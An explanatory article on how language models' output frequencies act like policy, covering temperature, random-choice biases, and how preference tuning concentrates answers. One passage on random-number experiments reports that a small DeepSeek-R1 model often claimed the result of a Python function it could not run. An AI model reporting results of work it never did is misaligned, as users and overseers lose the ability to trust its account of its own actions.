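# Language model output distributions as policy: which answers come up more often, and who benefits

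## What is an output distribution, and why call it a policy?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to a prompt, which consists of the user's question and any instructions the developer has put before it. The same prompt can produce different answers. If someone asks twice which accounting program to buy, the model may recommend a different product each time. Some answers come up more often than others, and the model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of each possible answer.

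For a single user, a lean of a few percentage points toward one answer hardly matters. But a popular chatbot answers much the same questions for millions of people, so a small lean can send a lot of business to one company or show one side of a political argument to far more readers than the other. The frequencies then work like a policy, even if nobody at the developer chose them.

### From prompt to answer

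A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, gives a toy example in which four candidate tokens score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities is called sampling, and a whole answer built this way is one sample from the output distribution.

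Many strings of tokens can express the same answer. For example, "Buy the first one" and "I'd go with the first" make the same recommendation. *Sample What You Say* (2026) therefore defines the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that express it. If a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, the sum includes every line of reasoning that ends in that answer. Open-ended text has too many possible responses to add up, so researchers usually estimate the sum by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answer comes up.

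Developers can change the probabilities before the draw. The best-known setting is temperature, written T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one again:

new probability of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

Programmers usually write the same operation as dividing each raw score by T before softmax, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) does. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. In the toy case, T = 0.5 raises the leading token from 64% to 87%, and T = 2 lowers it to 45%. The formula is undefined at T = 0, and *The Token Not Taken* notes that software usually treats zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

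Temperature alone never removes an option. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, every token keeps some positive probability, so developers usually combine temperature with truncation. Top-p truncation ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold p (often 0.9 to 0.95), and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, the toy case keeps its first three tokens, and the fourth token's probability drops from 2% to zero. If that token was the only route to some minority answer, the one asker in fifty who would have received that answer no longer does.

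Developers typically choose a temperature by ad hoc experiment for the application at hand, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods. A developer who tunes the setting until the prose reads well also changes how often each product or opinion comes up, probably without checking for this effect.

### A million people ask the same question

Suppose a million people ask which of two equally good products to buy, and the model favours the first by 55 to 45. Each conversation is a separate draw. The expected number of recommendations for each product depends on the temperature.

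| Temperature | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 525,000 | 475,000 |
| 1 | 550,000 | 450,000 |
| 0.5 | about 599,000 | about 401,000 |
| 0.1 | about 881,500 | about 118,500 |
| approaching 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

At T = 0.5, for instance, the formula squares both probabilities, giving 0.3025 and 0.2025, and the first is 59.9% of their sum. The totals vary little by chance. At T = 1 the standard deviation is about 500, so in roughly 95 runs out of 100 the first product's total would fall between 549,000 and 551,000.

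No user can see this skew, because it appears only across many conversations. Each user gets one sound recommendation of a good product. Even a suspicious user who asked ten times would get the second product more often than the first in about a quarter of cases. The model cannot alternate between the products, as a clerk might alternate between two suppliers, because an ordinary conversation contains no record of what other people got.

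The table makes the simplifying assumption that a single token determines the answer. Temperature acts on tokens, so when an answer can be worded in several ways, changing the temperature can reverse the order of the answers. A low temperature favors the most probable wording, which may not express the most probable answer. Suppose the model has two ways to begin recommending the first product, with probabilities of 30% and 25%, and only one way to begin recommending the second, with a probability of 45%. At T = 1, the first product leads by 55% to 45%. At T = 0.5, its share falls to 43%, and as T approaches 0, its share approaches 0 because the most probable opening recommends the second product.

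Raising the temperature is a poor way to correct a skew. In the example, the shares become equal only as T grows without limit, when every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely and the text turns to noise. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) tested something close to this by prompting models for random numbers, with equal shares as the target. It tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and a wide range of truncation settings, and a statistical test rejected the match to the target at every setting. Extremely high temperatures brought the numbers closer to the target, but the models then often failed to put their answer where the prompt required and produced more absurdly large values.

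### Two senses of "policy"

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token or, more coarsely, the whole response. Every output distribution is therefore part of a policy in this technical sense, which implies no praise or blame.

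In everyday use, a policy is a rule that an institution applies to everyone whose case fits, such as a bank's lending criteria. People judge such a policy by its effect on everyone it covers, and they expect someone to be able to defend it. An output distribution resembles such a policy in its reach and effects, but a developer may never have chosen the distribution or even know what it is.

Real users also differ from the million in the example. They word the question differently, and chatbots may add earlier conversations or search results to the prompt. If the model favoured the first product for some wordings and the second to the same degree for others, its answers would balance out overall. So the comparison with a policy is only as strong as the evidence that the model favours one product across the ways people really ask, and repeating one prompt a thousand times cannot provide that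 evidence.

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reasons about the model's responses as policies. The document sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company also uses it in training. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. A few of them may mean harm, but most are curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so telling all of them which chemicals to keep apart is probably right. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making such gases, because that wording points to a harmful aim.

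Askell and colleagues write that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because so many people with different needs send it messages. The best response is the one with the best overall results across everyone who might plausibly have sent the message. That can mean declining a task that only one user in a million would misuse, if the harm is grave enough. It can also mean helping with a task that most senders would misuse, if they could do little harm with it or the other senders would benefit greatly. The document dates from January 2026, and *Claude's Constitution* still opened with the same preface on Anthropic's website in late November 2026.

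This reasoning concerns risky requests, and applying it to recommendations takes a further step. The thought experiment looks for the one best response to many different senders, whereas in the two-product example the senders may all want the same thing and the responses vary. For recommendations, we would need to ask which spread of responses serves all the people who ask, and the passage on the 1,000 users doesn't answer that. Askell and colleagues come closer when they discuss opinions. They observe that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same, and they want it to avoid making people's views more alike.

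### What sampled shares are not

The share of conversations in which a model gives an answer is different from the number of options that one answer lists. If the model names both products every time, each appears in all million answers, and the model can favor one only by the order it lists them in or how warmly it describes them. Users often want a list. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for "a word that means happy" and may well want several. But a model that lists five options in every answer can still list the same five to everyone.

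People also confuse sampled shares with the probabilities that a model states. A model may write "50%" when asked what fraction of buyers prefer the first product, but recommend that product 55 times in a hundred. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tests for AI models, compared the two quantities on nine tasks. In one setting, it prompted a model repeatedly for one individual's response and pooled the results. In the other, it asked the model once for the percentages across the whole population. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they wrote out the percentages.

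*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes the same point about opinion polls, using 100 survey questions, 100 simulated respondents and GPT-4o, by now an old model. It concludes that the model has accurate information about the distribution but fails to produce answers in the right proportions when it generates them one at a time. Finding out how often a model gives each answer therefore requires counting its sampled answers rather than asking it for the shares.

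A stated probability may also express confidence that something is true. Askell and colleagues ask that Claude be "calibrated", meaning that it should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A model could meet that standard perfectly, tell every user that the two products are equally good, and still recommend the first to 550,000 people.

### Skewed compared with what?

A skew is a departure of the output distribution from a stated reference distribution, and there are several candidates for the reference:

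- Equal shares give every suitable option the same frequency.
- Population shares give each answer the frequency it has among a stated group of people, for example in a survey.
- Shares weighted by evidence or merit give an answer more often the better its support or quality; at the extreme, the best answer gets everything.
- The range of reasonable views requires that every answer an informed person could defend should appear, and sets no exact share for any of them.

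How we judge the 55–45 split depends on the target we choose. If the target is equal shares, the first product gets 50,000 recommendations too many. If a survey found that 70% of buyers prefer it, then by population shares it gets 150,000 too few. If it were plainly the better product, a strict merit standard would give it all one million. Someone who cares only about the range of reasonable answers would accept the split at T = 1 but object as T approaches 0 and the second product disappears. Published measurements also use different targets. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tests against equal shares, among other targets, while *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* uses responses to surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. People disagree about whether population shares are a sensible target at all.

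In this literature, "bias" often means skew, but it can mean something else. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, starts from a definition that doesn't depend on an outside standard. He compares the distribution of a system's outputs given a particular input with its distribution ignoring the input, and calls the system more biased the closer the two are. A model that recommended the two products 55 to 45 whatever users said they needed would be infinitely biased by this measure, and so would one that split them 50 to 50. Resnik stresses that bias in this sense is everywhere and often useful. Calling a bias harmful requires a further judgement about which information a system ought to use.

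### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a chatbot's model in stages, and each stage can change the probabilities of its outputs. They first train a base model, which only predicts text. Resnik describes a language model as a probability distribution fitted to human writing, which is better the more closely it matches the real distribution of that writing. A base model's leanings therefore start as frequencies in text. These frequencies don't measure how many people hold each view, because people who write a lot and pages that others copy count for more.

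This kind of training also gives the model no way to distinguish the frequencies it should rely on from those it shouldn't, because it learns them all as the same sort of regularity. Resnik gives three statements about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second happens to be true, and using it does no harm. Using the third at a party would mean assuming that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

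Developers next use supervised fine-tuning, training the base model further on examples of good replies so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. They then use preference tuning, which relies on judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the chatbot's model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

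In a position paper, Resnik argues that RLHF can reduce harmful biases only to a limited extent, because they are part of the representations that a model builds from its training text. The paper is more about prejudice than product recommendations. Even if he is right about prejudice, tuning could still change the frequencies that a model learns from the text, and preference tuning in particular tends to concentrate a model's answers on fewer options.

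## Can a model choose at random?

Random picks are the cleanest test of whether a model can spread its answers evenly across conversations. People can argue about the right reference distribution for most questions, but a request for a coin flip calls for equal shares of heads and tails, and neither is a better answer. The models that researchers have tested do badly at this.

### Numbers, letters and coins

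*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o on several such requests, with 200 separate calls for each at temperature 1.

| Request | Most frequent answer | Its share | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | about 4% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |

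When the prompt ruled out 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of calls. The most common answers between 1 and 100 from models in five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

The same experiments also tested unequal odds. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the prompt reversed the odds, its answer switched to B. So the instruction affected the output only by determining which option was more probable, and the model gave that option every time.

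For *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made 75,600 calls to six models, in seven languages and at six temperatures. For numbers from 1 to 10, every model gave 7 most often overall, though not in every language. Gemini 2.0 at temperature 2 gave 7 in every English call but in only 34% of Japanese ones. For numbers from 1 to 5, Coronado-Blázquez calculated the probability of getting such uneven counts if all five numbers were equally likely. Even for the least skewed combination of model, language and temperature, it was about 2 in a million billion. Python's random number function easily passed the same test.

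Writing out reasoning first doesn't solve the problem. One of the six models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, sometimes considered as many as 40 numbers before it answered. In more than 60% of calls its reasoning proposed running a Python function, and it often reported a result even though it could not run code. Its final answers were still far from evenly distributed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* had GPT-4o follow a sampling algorithm step by step. The share of answers that would have to change to match the target distribution fell only from 52% to 48%, because the algorithm starts from a random number, which the model also has to make up.

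### Are people any better?

The writer Ian Leslie reports in a newsletter essay that, when asked for a number, people choose 7 about 28% of the time and models more than 90%. These figures come from two different tests. The psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka found the 28% in 1976 by asking 558 people for a number from 0 to 9. The 90% comes from Springboards, an AI-advertising consultancy, which asked each model 100 times for a number from 1 to 10 and got 7 from GPT 92 times, Claude 90 times and Gemini 100 times. Leslie also cites a paper by Coronado-Blázquez for similar results. The paper supports the general point but contains neither figure. Its closest result is about 80%, for three of its six models.

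A fairer comparison uses the same range for people and models. *A short note on number preference* (Gauvrit and Delahaye, 2011) puts the human share of 7s at 30% for numbers from 0 to 9. For the same range, *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time, more than twice as often. Human preferences also vary. Gauvrit and Delahaye cite studies in which people chose 9 more often than 7 in Nigeria and 3 most often in Turkey.

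One explanation for the human habit of picking 7 is that people look for the digit that would seem most likely to have come from a random process. Gauvrit and Delahaye take this idea from the cognitive scientists Griffiths and Tenenbaum. It means that people maximise P(random | x) instead of sampling from P(x | random), which is the same for every digit x. The digits 0 and 9 are endpoints, and even numbers follow an obvious pattern, but 7 has no feature that would make it look like a deliberate choice. Kubovy and Psotka's results fit this explanation. When the experimenter casually added "like 7" to the request, the share of 7s fell to about 17%, presumably because 7 had become the obvious answer.

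### Habits, words and positions

The first cause of skewed picks is human habit in the training text. Coronado-Blázquez argues that models reproduce the numbers people give when they try to be random, rather than the numbers most common in text. If models followed general frequency, 1 would be their most common pick, but they almost never chose it. The popularity of 42 also supports this explanation, since it is a famous joke answer from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

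This argument relies on the outputs resembling human habits, but the resemblance is imperfect. Coronado-Blázquez links the models' frequent choice of 3 between 1 and 5 to a human liking for middle values, citing *Not all numbers are equal* (Towse, Loetscher and Brugger, 2014). But Towse and colleagues found that adults producing random sequences favour small numbers. Human habit may explain which number models choose most, but it can't explain the size of the skew, because a model that copied people faithfully would say 7 only about 30% of the time.

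Two other causes are a preference for particular words and a preference for an option's position or label. A single prompt can't distinguish them. If a model answers "sweet" when offered "sweet or bitter", it may favour the word or whichever option comes first. Reversing the order separates these two explanations. If the options have letters, a third version with the letters out of order is needed to separate position from label. The table shows how three imaginary models, each with one fixed preference, would answer.

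| Options as shown | Favours "sweet" | Favours the first position | Favours the letter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sweet, B: bitter | sweet | sweet | sweet |
| A: bitter, B: sweet | sweet | bitter | bitter |
| B: sweet, A: bitter | sweet | sweet | bitter |

In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) ran the order swap on 42 models, using 30 pairs of ordinary words and no letters. On average, the models chose one word of each pair 75.8% of the time when it came first and 40.7% when it came second. Across both orders, they chose the first option 67.5% of the time.

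When each word appears equally often in both positions, any remaining preference is for the word itself. Models chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 90.6% of answers, and "quiet" over "loud" in 87.1%. They favored the more common word in only 19 of the 30 pairs, so word frequency explains little of this. Some models chose almost entirely by position. One from Liquid AI took the first option in 82.4% of its answers and showed hardly any preference between words. Google's Gemini models showed little preference for position but strong preferences between words.

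Alonso wrote "choose one" in the prompt and didn't ask for a random choice, so a steady preference for "sweet" doesn't violate the instructions. The position effect is harder to excuse, because nobody wants the order of two words to decide the answer. Adding a sentence about black coffee before the question also raised the share of "bitter" from 10% to almost 100%.

An option's position and label affect a model's choice even when one answer is correct. In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave older, small models four-option questions whose correct answers were spread about evenly over A to D. Llama-3 favoured D and Bloomz favoured A, and both preferences were stronger when the models answered incorrectly. This suggests that a model falls back on position or label when the content doesn't settle the question, as in an arbitrary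 choice.

### When the model can see its earlier answers

Vo and colleagues tested whether a model chooses more evenly when it has a record of its own picks. They asked eight models each question in 30 fresh conversations and then 30 times in a row within one conversation, shuffling the options each time. The B-score of an answer is the difference between its two shares:

B-score(a) = share of a in fresh conversations − share of a in the single long conversation

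For GPT-4o and the number 7, the shares were about 70% and 10%, so the B-score was about 0.6. On random questions with four options, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% to 29%, close to the 25% of an even split. When the question asked for a preference, such as the model's favourite digit, that share fell only from 89% to 68%.

When a model is asked repeatedly for a random digit in one conversation, its answers are less skewed because the prompt includes its earlier answers. In fresh conversations, the prompt is the same each time, so the same digit is always the most probable. Once the conversation contains a 7, another 7 would make the list look less random, so other digits become more probable and the list evens out.

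These later picks still aren't independent draws, since anyone who can see the list can guess that a missing digit will come up soon. They also don't help people who each ask once in separate conversations, most of whom would still get 7.

Vo and colleagues interpret a B-score near zero on a preference question as a sign of genuine preference. That seems too strong, because a model might repeat an answer only to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The score is better evidence on questions that ask for a random choice, where repetition plainly goes against the request.

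### Sampling what is common and what is ideal

Choosing a digit involves no obvious value judgement, but answering many of the questions people ask does. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model's samples combine what is statistically common with what the model treats as ideal.

One experiment tested whether GPT-4's picks follow what is typical or also shift toward what is rated highly. It gave the model a list of 100 people's hours spent on an invented hobby called "glubbing", drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each figure. The prompt then asked the model to pick a sample number of hours. The picks averaged 46.7 when high figures earned the best grades, 36.5 when low figures did, and 45 when figures near the middle did. Asked separately for the average, GPT-4 gave about 45 every time, so it had not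 misread the data.

A sceptic could object that the grades look like a hint about which number the user wants. A second experiment avoids this problem by using 500 familiar quantities and no grades. In separate conversations, Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal hours, and simply the hours a person watches. They measured the shift as

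α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

where A is the stated average, I the stated ideal and S the sample. A positive α means that the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. This happened for 304 of the 444 quantities they could use, or 68%, where chance would give about half. Most of the other models they tested showed the same tendency. The experiment relies on the models' own statements of the average and the ideal, but those statements alone wouldn't push the third answer consistently in one direction.

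GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate was on the same side of its own stated average as the ideal time, and the ideal was usually shorter than the average. A hospital that planned its beds from these estimates would probably expect patients to leave earlier than they do.

A sampled figure that users take as a report of what is usual also includes a judgement about what is good, which people may not share. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared how far models and human subjects shifted towards the ideal on the same concepts and found practically no correlation (−0.02). They leave open how much of the ideal comes from the training text and how much from later tuning. The project page for *A Theory of LLM Sampling* advises developers to treat raw samples as "opinions with a moral tilt, not neutral draws".

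### What a real random number generator can fix

A model that can run code can use a random number generator to choose. For a known list, such as the numbers from 1 to 10, this solves the problem if the code actually runs. The model's habits, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options don't affect the draw. The generator can also use unequal odds if someone supplies the weights.

But most requests don't come with a list of options. Suppose a user asks for a random accounting program, and the model lists five products and has a random number generator pick one. A product's chance of being picked is its chance of getting onto the list, divided by five. A product that appears on 95% of the lists gets 19% of the recommendations, and one that appears on 2% gets 0.4%. Although the draw is fair, the first product gets almost 50 times as many recommendations as the second, because the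 model's choice of which products to list is skewed.

### Arbitrary picks with a beneficiary

A model's bias when choosing at random can affect people's interests, even though nobody gains when it picks 7. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) gives the example of models that write teaching material. A multiple-choice test should spread its correct answers evenly across positions, and if too many are C, students who guess C gain marks.

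In slides on their B-score work, Vo and colleagues report that the prompt "Randomly choose: Trump or Biden" produced Biden 100% of the time. Their experiments shuffled the order of the names, so position can't explain the result.

Tie-breaking among job applicants could do more practical harm. Suppose an employer asks a model to choose between two applicants with equal scores, and the model picks the first one as often as Alonso's models picked the first word. Out of 1,000 such ties, the applicant listed first would win about 675. If employers list applicants alphabetically, people whose surnames come early in the alphabet would benefit repeatedly. Shuffling the order would remove that advantage but not a preference for certain names. An external random draw would remove both, but only among applicants who tie. If the model also scored the applicants, a preference for certain names could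 already have raised some applicants' scores above their rivals', leaving no tie for the draw to break.

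## Why does preference tuning concentrate the answers?

Models pick the digit 7 far more often than people do, so some later stage of training probably amplifies the habits they learn from human text. Preference tuning is the most likely cause. In its usual form, it can make a model give one answer almost every time, even if the raters or the model before tuning favored that answer only slightly.

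### What the training maximises

Preference tuning starts with a model that already writes fluent answers. Papers call it the reference policy and write its probabilities as π_ref. "Starting model" is a clearer name because it doesn't imply that the final answers should match the model's.

Let R(y) be the reward model's score for an answer y. Developers look for the probabilities π that maximise

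average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence in the second term measures how much the tuned model differs from the starting model. It is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over answers y drawn from the tuned model. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing, and large if the tuned model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. The penalty helps keep the text coherent while training raises the reward.

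GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what this training would produce if it worked perfectly. The best possible probabilities have a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) ÷ ζ

where ζ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put both terms of the objective inside one average. The objective then equals −β times the average of log π(y) − log[π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)]. The expression in square brackets is ζ × π*(y), so the whole objective equals β log ζ − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

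Comparing two answers, a and b, removes ζ:

π*(a) ÷ π*(b) = [π_ref(a) ÷ π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) ÷ β)

The gap in reward between two answers is divided by β, which is usually small, and then exponentiated. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two answers that are equally likely under the starting model, with rewards 0.1 apart and β = 0.001. The higher-reward answer ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, or more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times.

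### From raters' shares to answer shares

Whether 0.1 is a large gap depends on the scale of the rewards. Reward models usually take their scale from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

share of raters who prefer a to b = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

If a share p of raters prefers a, the best-fitting gap in reward is therefore log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The very large ratio above starts from a gap of 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5 to 47.5 split among raters.

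Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combine the two steps. Putting the Bradley–Terry gap into the ratio gives

odds of a over b = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often, so the starting odds are 1. If 80% of raters prefer a and β is 0.1, the tuned odds are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1, and the tuned model gives the majority's answer about 99.9999% of the time. If only 55% prefer a, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and its share is 88%. DPO skips the reward model but has the same optimum, so these results apply to it too.

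| Raters who prefer the answer | Its share at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, the values in the two right-hand columns. The model would reproduce the raters' shares only at β = 1.

This is the temperature formula with β in place of T and the raters' shares in place of the model's probabilities. The 88% matches the 881,500 recommendations in a million that a 55–45 model gave at T = 0.1. Here, though, training has built the sharpening into the model, so users get it even at the ordinary temperature of 1.

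The starting model matters most when the raters are nearly split. If it gave the majority's answer only 10% of the time and the minority's answer 90%, then with 80% of raters in favour of the majority's answer and β = 0.1, the tuned model would give that answer 99.999% of the time. With 55% in favour, it would give it only about 45% of the time, so the minority's answer would still be more common.

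Slocum and colleagues also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Their formula for several answers raises each option's share of first choices to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, and with a starting model that gives the four options equal probability, about one answer in 23,000 would be anything other than the minimum wage. With a single rival, 55% support produced 88% of the answers. The leader's share is much higher here because the other 45% of people split three ways, and the formula compares the leader with each rival separately.

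Slocum and colleagues attribute the concentration of answers to the KL penalty, even though weakening the penalty makes the concentration worse. They argue that the penalty both holds the model near its starting point and rewards variety for its own sake, with a single number, β, setting the strength of both effects. A developer who lowers β so that the model can learn more from the raters therefore also weakens the reward for variety. They propose soft preference learning, which sets the two strengths separately.

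GX-Chen and colleagues find that, with a small β, the answers still concentrate when the two distributions in the KL term are swapped, a change that some hoped would prevent it. They also find that the size of β and the gaps in reward matter more than the direction of the penalty. Textbooks say this "forward" version spreads probability over every good option, but that description fits a different problem, in which a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one.

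### When two answers earn the same reward

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the starting model. Suppose a starting model recommends one good product 38% of the time and an equally good one 2% of the time, and otherwise gives useless answers. Training that rewards both products equally removes the useless answers and leaves the products at 95% and 5%. The rarer product's share has risen, but the ratio is still 19 to 1. Changing β can't alter this ratio, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that the same holds for forward KL.

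The rarer product would need a reward higher by β times the logarithm of the starting ratio to become as likely as the more common one. At β = 0.1 and a starting ratio of 19 to 1, that gap is about 0.29, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means that 57% of raters would have to prefer the rarer product.

Equal rewards are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong, as in training on mathematics problems. In this setting Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the trouble starts before any penalty comes in, with the goal of maximising average reward. They define an answer's advantage as its reward minus the model's current average, and they prove that during idealised training

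rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ × advantageᵢ − pⱼ × advantageⱼ

Preference tuning concentrates the answers because a model learns from the answers it samples, so a frequent answer gets more of the updates. Suppose a model recommends product A 30% of the time and product B 20% of the time, and gives a worthless answer the other 50%. Recommending either product gets a reward of 1, and the worthless answer gets 0. The average reward is 0.5, so each product has an advantage of 0.5. The push on an answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows even though the two are equally good, and the larger lead makes the next pushes more unequal.

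Sinha and colleagues illustrate the effect with a program that moves through a grid towards either of two end points with the same reward. There were 35 routes to one and 7 to the other. The program found both early in training, but ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. The same may happen with a language model, since an answer that it can phrase in many ways has more routes leading to it.

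They call this collapse inevitable, which is right when rewards differ and there is no penalty, because average reward is then highest if the model always gives the best answer. "Inevitable" is too strong for ties, since any split between A and B earns the full reward and the objective favours neither. The drift comes from how training approaches the optimum, and it slows as the worthless answers disappear, because the advantages of A and B both shrink towards zero.

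Their proof also leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, perfect training ends at the fixed ratio that GX-Chen and colleagues derive. Real training may not reach that ratio, and one experiment suggests that the feedback matters even with a penalty. Sinha and colleagues used a common reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty to tune a small Gemma model on puzzles with several valid solutions. On puzzles about cause and effect, the tuned model's samples covered 16% of the valid solutions. When they divided each reward by how often its answer came up, coverage rose to 44%.

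### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that, in practice, equally good answers don't receive equal rewards, because raters tend to favour text that feels familiar. They call the resulting skew in preference data typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people come to like things they have encountered before, and that they judge statements truer when they are easy to read.

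They model it by adding a term to the reward:

R(y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y)

A base model gives high probability to text that resembles a lot of other text, so its probability stands in for familiarity. A positive α means that raters give familiar text extra credit. Putting this reward into the optimum multiplies the exponent on the starting model, and among answers of equal true quality the result is

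π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

This sharpens the starting model's distribution. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a starting split of 70 to 30 becomes about 84 to 16. If α is ten times β, the exponent is 11, and the leading answer gets 99.99%. Typicality bias therefore makes tuning widen the gap between two equally good answers, which tuning would preserve if their rewards were equal.

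To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset whose raters scored each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, and measured how probable each response was, per token, under two large base models. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Their estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each standard deviation by which a response was more probable than the other multiplied its odds of getting the higher helpfulness score by about 1.4 to 1.5. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

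A broader check found weaker evidence of the same tendency. Across five base models and four preference datasets, the base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of those datasets, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias.

The tests give stronger evidence of a correlation between familiarity and ratings than of a bias. Of two equally correct responses, the more typical one may be clearer or better organised, and so deserve its higher score. We also cannot put 0.57 straight into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from averages per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. They present typicality bias as a more fundamental cause than the training method, but their formula divides α by β, so how much the bias matters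 depends on the strength of the penalty. Majority amplification would also remain if α were zero.

The experiment tested the wording of responses in general and didn't look at brands. A well-known brand might benefit from the same tendency, since its name is more probable in ordinary text.

### One score for raters who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even when raters want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on the share of comparisons each answer wins, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.

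The winner under this rule may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and voting theory, notes that the Borda count can fail to select it. B has the highest Borda total here because nobody ranks it last. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the table puts B about 0.31 above A. With β = 0.1, a model that gave every answer equally often before tuning would give B about 95% of the time afterward, although 60% of raters prefer A.

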